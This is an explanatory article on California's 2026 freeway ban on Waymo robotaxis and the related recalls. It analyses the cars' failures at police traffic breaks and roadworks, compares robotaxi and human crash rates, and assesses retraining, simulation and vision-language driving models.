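On 11 November, California barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The state pointed out that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo described the events as "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but it also stopped its freeway service in every other market.

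Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November for 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. It reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents. At the end of the month it was still working on a repair and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

### A police car that is not there to be overtaken

The other incident behind California's ban happened on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. As Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, this opens a gap in the traffic so that crews can work on the road ahead, in this case to clear debris.

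A Waymo car tried to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers, and an officer steered a patrol car into its path. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers used their vehicles to block the car before it stayed back with the other traffic.

It usually makes sense to overtake a slow vehicle when the road ahead of it is empty. During a traffic break, however, the road is empty because police are holding traffic back, and there may be people on foot further along. A planner that checks only for obstacles would rate the empty road as a good path, even though no one should drive there.

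Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before he moved to California, and his first one also confused him. He stayed behind the patrol cars because he guessed that an officer swerving in front of him wanted him to. The Waymo car may have failed to recognise the patrol cars as police vehicles, or it may have recognised them but failed to interpret their movements. The video doesn't show which fault occurred, and each would need a different fix.

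### Losing sight of the officer

A collision on 8 May 2026 led to a separate recall, 26E087, which Waymo filed on the same day as the one for closed lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), from a car enthusiasts' site, gives the fullest account. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and one of them signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

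A crash report that Platform Aeronaut republishes probably describes the same event, although the day is blacked out. It places the crash in Austin in May 2026, at a junction where police were directing traffic. An officer had directed the other car into the junction. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 miles per hour and slowed to yield, but the two cars still touched. Nobody reported an injury, and both cars needed towing.

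AutoSpies concludes that the car "forgot" the officer's order. To act correctly, a car has to keep an instruction in memory after the person who gave it disappears from view. Suppose officers' orders to stop last 30 seconds on average, and that an order is equally likely to end at any moment. If the car loses sight of the officer for t seconds, the chance that the order is still in force is

P = e^(−t/30).

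After 3 seconds this is about 90 per cent, so the car should stay where it is. Software that looked only at the current image would find no officer and treat the junction as ordinary. Uber's test car in Tempe similarly lost track of the pedestrian's earlier positions.

If the car stores an order to stop for too long, it stays stopped when it could drive on. If it may move only when the chance that the order still applies has fallen below 1 per cent, it waits for 138 seconds unless it detects the officer again. If the officer has left, the car needlessly blocks the junction for more than two minutes. These figures are invented, but a car that never discarded an order would need a remote assistant to release it.

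The software may instead have retained the officer's order but misinterpreted it. Drivers often stop to let crossing traffic pass before setting off. If the software interpreted the officer's signal as "let these cars through", it would have treated the order as complete once they had gone. The crash report is also consistent with this explanation, because it describes the car as stopping and then proceeding "after cross traffic cleared". A longer memory would not correct that mistake. The software would have to treat a signal to stop as binding until an officer signals the car to go.

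Waymo began installing an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The traffic break happened on a freeway that same day, but the recall concerns junctions, so the incident does not show that this update failed. By the end of November, the whole fleet had been using the update for less than a month.

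### Cruise and Tesla

The most serious case of a car setting off again happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but also hit her, and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, badly injuring her.

In the recall it filed the following month, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, which made the car pull over. Pulling over is sensible after a minor sideways knock, because it clears the lane and gets the passengers away from traffic. It is the wrong response when someone may be under the car, and in this case it caused further injury.

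California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October. The company's fix made a car stay still after a collision of this kind. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service, so the fix never had a proper test with the public.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into the driver assistance system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), citing 58 reports of traffic violations. In some reports, the car drove through a red light, while in others it stopped and then moved off before the light had changed. Six reports described crashes after a car entered a junction against a red light. A supervising driver may have only a second or two to react when a stationary car suddenly sets off.

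A car may run a red light because it misreads the signal or reads the one for the neighbouring lane. Covariate shift can contribute when the signal looks unusual. After a video appeared to show a Waymo car running a red light in Dallas, the company said that the light had been "heavily dimmed". Concept shift does not explain these failures, because stopping at a red light is the usual rule.

NHTSA found that several of the Tesla incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and noted that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there. Tesla's action would also help at other junctions if it corrected how the software matches signals to lanes, but not if it only changed the stored information about Joppa.

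### Do the repairs generalise?

A repair generalises if it also works in situations other than those the engineers used to make it. Waymo's cars drove past cones in May, received a freeway update that was supposed to help them recognise construction zones better, and drove past cones again in November. The repeat suggests that the software may have learned only the examples it was given.

The school buses are a weaker example, because several different faults can make a car pass a stopped bus. The November 2025 update may have completely removed the conflict with the rule about priority vehicles, while cars kept passing buses for another reason, such as failing to detect the stop arm. Investigators need to know the cause of each incident to tell whether the update failed or fixed only one of several faults. Part of NHTSA's aim is to find those causes.

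Raw counts are also misleading when a fleet is growing. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 driverless cars in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, 46 per cent more. If each car drove as much as before, a repair that cut incidents per mile by almost a third would leave the total unchanged. Waymo also expanded its freeway service to Miami in May and to Austin in September, which gave the cars new roadworks to deal with.

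The incidents are not independent either. If the Burlingame cars are among the eight, 18 of the 24 freeway incidents took place on four days. All the cars run much the same software, so if one car fails to recognise a closure, the next will probably miss it too. The 24 incidents may therefore reflect ten or fewer difficult closures, which is a small sample for judging a repair. The repeated failures are also a concern because a human driver who misreads a row of cones usually does so alone, whereas seven Waymo cars made the mistake on the same day.

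For the same reason, a quiet period proves little. Suppose the fleet met a closure of the difficult kind once every 50 days on average, and that the June update had made no difference to such closures. The chance of meeting none in the 98 days between 25 June and 1 October would be

e^(−98/50) ≈ 0.14,

or about one in seven. Three months without an incident could easily have been luck.

An update can also disrupt a part of the software that nobody changed, as the August 2025 release did. A company would miss this if it tested only the behaviour the update was meant to improve.

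Waymo could answer many of these questions by publishing how many closures its cars met before and after the June update and how many they handled correctly. A test on closures that the engineers had held back from the repair work would show even more about how well the fix generalises, and could reveal learned shortcuts like the reliance on cones in the *Fail2Drive* simulations. California's terms for lifting its ban are broader than the incidents that led to it. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, not only that they would now stop at the Burlingame roadworks.

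## Do self-driving cars crash more or less than human drivers?

On city streets in the places where Waymo has driven most, its cars have crashed much less often per mile than human drivers. This crash rate is the best evidence on whether Waymo's cars are more or less dangerous than human drivers, but it does not reflect the 11 freeway incidents behind the company's November 2026 recall, because Waymo reported no collisions in them. Most other companies do not publish enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate.

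### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars and compares them with human drivers' rates on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The figures include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

| Crashes with | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
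|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

Waymo shows its intervals only as error bars on charts. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The table's intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming that crashes are independent and that the human benchmark crash rate is exactly right. The intervals therefore account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark.

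Waymo's researchers first applied much of this method in peer-reviewed studies. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer intersection crashes than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The mileage has since grown almost fivefold, and the reductions have remained similar.

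The number of accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

Waymo's injury crash rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the size of Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark.

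### How to build a human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police records from the counties where the cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and divide the number of vehicles that crashed by the miles passenger vehicles drove.

A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts each of its cars that crashes, so the human rate it is compared with should also count vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that crashed as often as the average driver would have a rate of 3.3, and comparing that with 1.9 would make it look 74 per cent worse than human drivers.

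Reporting thresholds also differ. Robotaxi companies have had to report very minor contact, and in 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. NHTSA estimates that people fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo's researchers raise the human rate for injury crashes to allow for this. Without the correction, that rate would drop from 3.77 to about 2.6 and the reduction from 82 to about 74 per cent. They don't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers.

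The last step is to adjust for location. In an invented city, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles in the centre. Their average is

0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8.

A robotaxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving in the centre should instead be compared with

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2.

If the fleet's rate is 3, it is 7 per cent higher than the city average but 42 per cent lower than the rate for human drivers on the same mix of streets. Waymo uses the second comparison, which is fairer in principle but depends on how well the researchers know where people drive and crash.

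### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, built a separate benchmark. The main difficulty in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) was deciding which robotaxi crashes to count. The researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes on public roads met this standard, even with the doubtful cases included.

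Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 per cent lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95 per cent interval 60 to 75). For crashes with a known injury, the rates were 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers.

The two benchmarks for human drivers differ widely in San Francisco. The IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.9 after the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's is 6.71. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets its cars use most, which probably explains much of the gap. Waymo's own crash rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below its benchmark but about 64 per cent below the corrected IIHS figure, so the claim of "90 per cent safer" depends on the location adjustment.

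Road speed may explain part of the difference too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Correcting for this would require mileage by speed limit, which nobody has published.

Robotaxis also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates this effect by comparing crashes above a set level of severity. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless cars' crashes and 66 per cent of the human drivers'. Among driverless cars with someone aboard, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire even when the car is empty, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury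 crashes. The fall in airbag crashes is good evidence that the cars crash less, though empty cars may still exaggerate the fall in injuries.

Critics can also object that nearly all this evidence comes partly from Waymo, which files the crash reports, supplies the mileage, and employs the researchers who built the main benchmark. Even the IIHS study relies on Waymo's mileage, and two of its authors had earlier co-written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. Waymo answers that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data. Misreported mileage alone could explain the IIHS result only if Waymo had overstated its mileage about threefold.

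Insurance claims do not depend on which crashes people report to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a study with Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent respectively.

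### Cruise, Zoox, Tesla and Baidu

Waymo's crash record is weak evidence of how safe other companies' cars are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo had fewer crashes per million miles than the human drivers, and Cruise had significantly more, though Cruise's rate was based on only about 750,000 miles.

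Zoox cars had 53 crashes in the IIHS data, 10 of them serious enough to count, but the company had not published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The rate would be 5 per million miles if the cars had driven 2 million miles, worse than the human drivers' 4.06, but only 1 per million if they had driven 10 million, better than Waymo's. Most of the 53 crashes may have happened with a safety driver aboard, since Zoox was still mainly testing at the time.

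*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) examines the crash rates Tesla has published for its driver assistance. A human supervises those cars, so the rates describe the driver and the system together. They are not reliable evidence of how often Tesla's driverless robotaxis crash, and there seems to be no independent crash rate for the robotaxis.

The same is true of Baidu's Apollo Go. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) used field data from driverless taxis in China to look for the circumstances that lead to emergency braking, but did not set out to calculate a crash rate.

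### Are dawn, dusk and turns more dangerous?

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, used a different method that doesn't require mileage data. They matched each of 548 crashes of automated vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same place or a similar one within five miles. They also controlled for the day of the week and the time of day, then used a regression to find which features were more common in the automated vehicles' crashes.

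| Feature of the crash | Odds ratio, automated to human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55–10.79 |
| Vehicle turning | 1.99 | 1.42–2.78 |
| Rear-end collision | 0.46 | 0.32–0.66 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20–0.58 |
| Vehicle going straight | 0.30 | 0.18–0.50 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that automated vehicles are generally safer than human drivers but more likely to crash at dawn or dusk and when turning. They suggest that changing light interferes with the sensors and that turning requires more awareness of the surroundings, but did not test either explanation.

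An odds ratio from a study that contains only crashes is not a risk per mile. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes in daylight and 5 at dusk, while automated cars that drive the same miles have 10 and 2. The odds ratio for dusk is

(2 / 10) ÷ (5 / 100) = 4,

yet the automated cars had 60 per cent fewer crashes at dusk. These figures are invented, but the study's 5.25 could arise in the same way. For the same reason, an odds ratio of 0.34 for rain does not show that automated vehicles are safer in rain.

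Another weakness of the dusk result is that the higher odds appear only after adjusting for other features of the crashes, which the researchers did both by matching and in a separate regression on the full data. Before adjustment, 3.5 per cent of automated vehicles' crashes in the full data, which include vehicles with driver assistance, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9 per cent of human drivers'. Because the matching controls for time of day, the matched estimate probably depends on a few groups in which crashes at similar hours happened in different light.

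The crash data for automated vehicles and human drivers also cover different things. California's reports on automated vehicles include very minor crashes, while the data on human drivers come from police records. Some "automated" crashes also happened while a person was driving, including 72 per cent of those in which an automated vehicle rear-ended a human-driven one.

Newer evidence on turns suggests the opposite. Jang looked only at driverless cars and found that the share of their crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the share for human drivers. However, he used a language model to classify the crash descriptions and could not measure how accurately it recognised such crashes. He also warns that the two studies are not directly comparable because they define turning crashes differently.

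### Do other drivers hit them from behind more often?

*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) covers reports from 2014 to 2017. Other drivers hit these early test cars from behind about twice as often as ordinary cars had minor rear-end collisions. But the companies had to report bumps that most drivers would never mention to the police, which could account for much of the difference.

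The IIHS study excludes most of those bumps. In two-vehicle crashes, other vehicles hit driverless Waymo cars from behind 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 times for human-driven cars. The ratio is 0.60 (interval 0.35 to 1.03), so Waymo's true rate is unlikely to be much higher than the human rate, but its 13 crashes of this kind are too few to establish that it is lower. Waymo cars hit another vehicle from behind twice, a rate 91 per cent below the human one.

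Rear-end crashes make up a large share of Waymo's crashes because its rate of other crashes is even further below that of human drivers. In the company's figures to June 2026, about half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of 183) were rear-end crashes. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 1,024 injury crashes, about a sixth of them (169) rear-end.

Investigations of Cruise and Zoox found that unexpected braking can cause rear-end crashes. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) found that the odds of a rear-end crash in automated mode were 49 per cent higher if the vehicle was slowing down. This finding does not show whether the vehicle had a good reason to slow down.

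Jang compares how often driverless cars rear-end other vehicles with how often they are rear-ended. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so for human drivers as a whole the ratio of strikes to times struck is 1. For driverless cars it was 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one strike for every eight times they were struck. Careful following would lower the ratio, but so would abrupt braking, because it makes others hit the car more often.

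He finds no sign of abrupt braking in the data, because driverless cars were stationary in 52 per cent of their rear-end crashes and human-driven ones in 65 per cent. This is weak evidence, since a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, which would lower the share of stationary cars. How many of these crashes resulted from needless braking cannot be determined from the public data without a record of how hard each car braked before the impact, and why.

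Waymo says its crash rates include collisions with its cars when they stop unexpectedly. The rates do not include crashes in which no vehicle touches a Waymo car. For example, if the driver behind a braking robotaxi stops in time but the next driver hits that driver's car, the crash is not counted. Human benchmarks leave out such crashes too, so the omission skews the comparison only if robotaxis cause them more or less often than people do.

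### What past miles can prove

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a very long driving record may contain few or none. If a fleet drives n miles without one, the rule from the school-bus example gives an upper limit on its fatal crash rate of about 3/n per mile, with 95 per cent confidence.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this to the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles without a death. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the fleet would have to drive further. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) estimates that an automated heavy lorry would need 241 million miles without a fatality for 99 per cent confidence.

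Waymo has almost reached RAND's distance, but it does not publish fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At most three of the crashes in its table were fatal.

RAND's benchmark is also not the best one for city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. The table gives the 95 per cent upper limit on Waymo's rate for each possible number of fatal crashes.

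| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

With zero or one fatal crash, the limit is below the human rate of 2.2, but with two it is not. A single crash could therefore change whether the record shows a lower death rate. The comparison is clearer for less severe crashes because there are more of them and the difference from human drivers is large.

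### When the conditions change

The 3/n rule assumes that the rate stays the same, and that future miles resemble past ones. Suppose a fleet has driven 270 million miles without a fatal crash, 1 per cent of them on freeways. The upper limit for the whole record is 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the 2.7 million freeway miles alone only limit the freeway rate to

3 / 2.7 million ≈ 111 per 100 million.

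If the fleet now does a fifth of its driving on freeways, we can conclude from its record only that its future rate is below about 0.2 × 111 ≈ 22 per 100 million. This upper limit is 20 times higher than before, although the cars are the same and no accident has happened. These figures are invented, but Waymo does leave freeways out of its published rate comparison because it has driven relatively few miles on them.

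New software raises the same problem. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and added about 100 million in the first half of 2026, or 17 million a month. If a version ran on the whole fleet for a month without a fatal crash, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate would still be about 18 per 100 million miles, eight times the human rate. Waymo therefore combines data from different versions, as is common in vehicle safety research, and relies on its own tests before each release to catch problems. Combining versions is reasonable if each drives much like the last, but a release can change how cars behave in particular situations. The August 2025 release, for example, made some cars drive past stopped school buses.

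Results in new cities have so far been better. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent above the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in about half a million miles. By June 2026, the cars had driven 21 million miles there, with 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's rate in Atlanta, a newer market, is also within the range of the older cities. But none of the five areas gets much snow, so this record doesn't show how safely the cars would drive in a snowy city.

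Insurers face the same problem when they set a price for a new city. A common solution is credibility weighting, which combines the city's own record with the record elsewhere:

estimated rate = Z × rate in the new city + (1 − Z) × rate elsewhere, where Z = n / (n + k).

Here n is the mileage in the new city, and k is larger when the insurer expects cities to be more alike. Suppose, with numbers that are also invented, that the fleet has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles elsewhere and 2 in its first million miles in the new city. With k = 9 million, Z is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.83 per million miles. With k = 1 million, Z is 0.5 and the estimate is 1.35. The two estimates use the same crash record and differ only because of the insurer's judgement about how well experience elsewhere carries over.

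### Harm that a crash rate does not count

Crash rates leave out failures that don't cause a collision, such as a stationary robotaxi making an ambulance 40 minutes late or a self-driving car passing a school bus while a child is crossing. Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout, and a fleet's crash rate could keep falling even if it had many more such evenings.

Potter notes that Waymo has defended itself in disputes by citing its 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes, a figure that describes surface streets. California still barred its cars from freeways over roadworks and police there, so Waymo and its regulators can both be right about the facts.

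Some violations lead to crashes, so counting them can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Eleven entries into closed freeway lanes without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if each entry had a one in five chance of ending in a collision, the chance of none in 11 would be 0.8¹¹ ≈ 9 per cent. The real risk may be far lower, but 11 entries are too few to establish that, and a car that enters a closed lane could hit people working there on foot.

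## What helps the cars cope with change?

After Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in May 2026, the company updated the software in an attempt to improve how they handled closures, and let them return to freeways. When cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, Waymo paused all freeway driving, which kept the cars away from freeway closures but did not improve their ability to handle them. Other remedies, such as a safer way of stopping, apply once a car is already in trouble.

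### Retraining on the fleet's own driving

Waymo uses a program called the Critic to search its driving logs for poor behaviour. Riders and local residents also report problems, and other programs label and sort the recordings. A model that imitated a recorded mistake would repeat it, so Waymo generates a better alternative for each event, such as a path that stays out of a coned-off lane. It retrains the models on these alternatives, then uses the Critic to check in simulation whether the problem has gone.

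Waymo builds the Critic, the simulator and the driving software from the same underlying model, though it says the Critic keeps the driving software from "grading its own homework". If that model treats an unusual row of cones as harmless, the car may drive through it and the Critic may fail to flag the mistake. Reports from police and passengers avoid this weakness because they do not depend on the model.

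Waymo's descriptions of the process include no figure for how much it reduces errors. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the chip maker Nvidia (2025) tested whether more recordings improve its own driving model. With 100,000 video clips, the closest of the model's six predicted paths was on average 1.02 metres from the human driver's. This error fell to 0.88 metres with 500,000 clips, but only to 0.87 with two million. The open-loop test used a small version of the model and the same number of training steps for every run, so a larger model trained for longer might have gained more from the extra clips. An average like this is also a poor measure of how the model handles rare scenes, which are the main reason for searching a fleet's recordings.

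Waymo's recalls give a rough idea of how long a repair takes. Waymo completed one repair eight weeks after the first school-bus violation it linked to its August 2025 release. After the crash involving a police officer's hand signals, the update took six months to reach the whole fleet. The 2026 freeway update took six weeks, and passengers could not ride on freeways again until late July, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Most power cuts and many roadworks end sooner than that, so retraining usually helps only with the next change of the same kind.

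A repair can also make the car worse elsewhere, because the same weights produce its responses to many different scenes. Suppose that 1 per cent of the uniformed people standing at the kerb are directing traffic, and engineers repeat recordings of them 50 times in the training data so that the network learns to obey them. Their share of the kerbside scenes in the data rises to

(0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99) ≈ 0.34.

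When it is unclear whether a person is directing traffic, the network now estimates the chance at 34 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If the planner stops the car whenever that estimate is above 10 per cent, the car will start stopping for security guards. (These figures are invented.) Engineers can correct the estimate or add recordings of guards, but they have to discover the problem first.

### Practising in simulation

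A simulator can produce thousands of versions of a rare event that a company's cars might take years to meet on the road. But if the simulator only replays a recorded drive, the other road users do not react to the car, and the results can be misleading. If the car brakes for a cyclist and the original driver did not, the vehicle behind may run into it, and the simulator counts a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. The simulator can also miss a danger when the car pushes into a gap, because no recorded driver will speed up to close it.

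Reactive simulation, in which other road users respond to the car, reduces both errors and can be used for training with rewards and penalties as well as for testing. But software trained among simulated drivers who always give way may learn to push in.

Both methods usually start from recorded situations. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, can generate new ones. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data that match the camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and traffic, or describe the weather or a whole scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene with lidar data.

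When simulators reconstruct recorded scenes, their images break down if the car strays too far from the original route. In its own tests, Nvidia excluded events in which the car was more than 4 metres from its recorded path. The World Model fills in the missing views with plausible images, though nothing in the recording confirms that they are right. Long scenes also need a lot of computing power and tend to lose quality, so Waymo built a more efficient version for them. The announcement does not report how much the cars' driving improves with practice in these scenes.

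For ordinary driving, engineers can check a simulator by comparing how the same software drives in a real situation and in a simulated copy of it. Waabi, a Canadian developer, claims a realism score of 99.7 per cent from its own paired tests, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waymo relies on internal benchmarks. Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, thinks companies should have to prove that their simulators are realistic before regulators use simulated tests to approve cars. Her demand is reasonable, although it would favour Waabi because the company already has a score to show.

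Engineers cannot stage a tornado for a paired test, but they can check parts of such a scene, for example by comparing simulated lidar readings of standing water with real ones from a test track. They can also hold back recordings of real rare events and check whether the simulator correctly predicts which ones the car mishandles. This is a harder test, but it covers only the kinds of events that someone has recorded.

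More simulated driving cannot make up for what the simulator gets wrong. If the software handles three million simulated scenes without a failure, its failure rate in the simulator is probably below one in a million, by the 3/n rule. But if one real scene in 1,000 contains something the simulator gets wrong, and the car fails in 1 per cent of those, its real failure rate is at least one in 100,000.

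Waymo's February announcement included a simulated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac. Two months later, a Waymo car in San Antonio detected real floodwater and drove into it. Waymo did not say in the announcement whether its cars had practised in the flooded scene, and a flood in a cul-de-sac may be poor practice for one on a fast road. Waymo writes that no amount of simulation can replicate what its cars meet on the road, though its large fleet gives it a commercial reason to say so.

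### Models with broader knowledge

A vision-language model is trained on much more than driving, so it may recognise a scene that no driving recording contains. A vision-language-action model also produces a path for the car.

Waymo's EMMA, a 2024 research model built on Google's Gemini, was an early example. It took in camera images and wrote out the car's path as text. Its developers, Hwang and colleagues, reported strong open-loop results, but the model could process only a few images at a time, used no lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

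Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation of its next move, for example that it will move left because a truck has stopped on the right. A second network then uses the images and the explanation to refine a random sequence of accelerations and steering curves into a path over several steps. Nvidia trained the model on 700,000 clips whose explanations link each driving decision to something visible in the scene.

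In open-loop tests on difficult scenes, a model trained with explanations had an error of 0.87 metres on the closest of its six paths, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained without them. In more ordinary scenes, the improvement was only about 5 per cent.

The closed-loop evidence is weaker. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each, the car left the road in 11 per cent, down from 17. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, but both figures are uncertain by 2 or 3 points, so the drop could easily be chance. When Nvidia counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the average distance between incidents hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres. The other road users also repeated their recorded movements rather than reacting to the car.

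A test car running Alpamayo-R1 drove through city streets without human intervention. Nvidia gives no mileage for this test, so it shows little more than that the system can run in a car. Waymo uses a vision-language model in its fleet, but the company's crash rates do not show how much the model contributes. Waymo says the model is useful for tasks such as reading an officer's hand signals, and one of the company's November recalls concerned such signals.

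General models also seem to lose some of their broader knowledge when engineers train them to drive. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions about causes in real traffic scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than general models with the same language component. Models that answered well were no better at predicting how the car's path should change when the scene changed.

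Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says in the Axios article *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest models still hallucinate, meaning they produce false output presented as certain. This is one reason to check every proposed path with a separate program, as Waymo does.

### Slow answers and doubtful explanations

Writing an explanation takes time, and the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) concludes that wordy reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Nvidia reports a total delay of 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1, including 70 milliseconds to write the explanation. Other researchers measured much longer delays. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the publicly released version on a compact desktop computer built for AI, and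 *FlashDrive* (2026) presents a method for speeding it up. The last column shows how far a car travels during each delay at 15 metres per second.

| Measurement | Delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, one path | 0.10 seconds | 1.5 metres |
| *FlashDrive*, one path, before speeding up | 0.70 seconds | 11 metres |
| The same, after | 0.16 seconds | 2.3 metres |
| Jeon and colleagues, one path | About 4 seconds | 60 metres |
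| The same team, six paths, before speeding up | 13.3 seconds | 200 metres |
| The same, after | 4.1 seconds | 62 metres |

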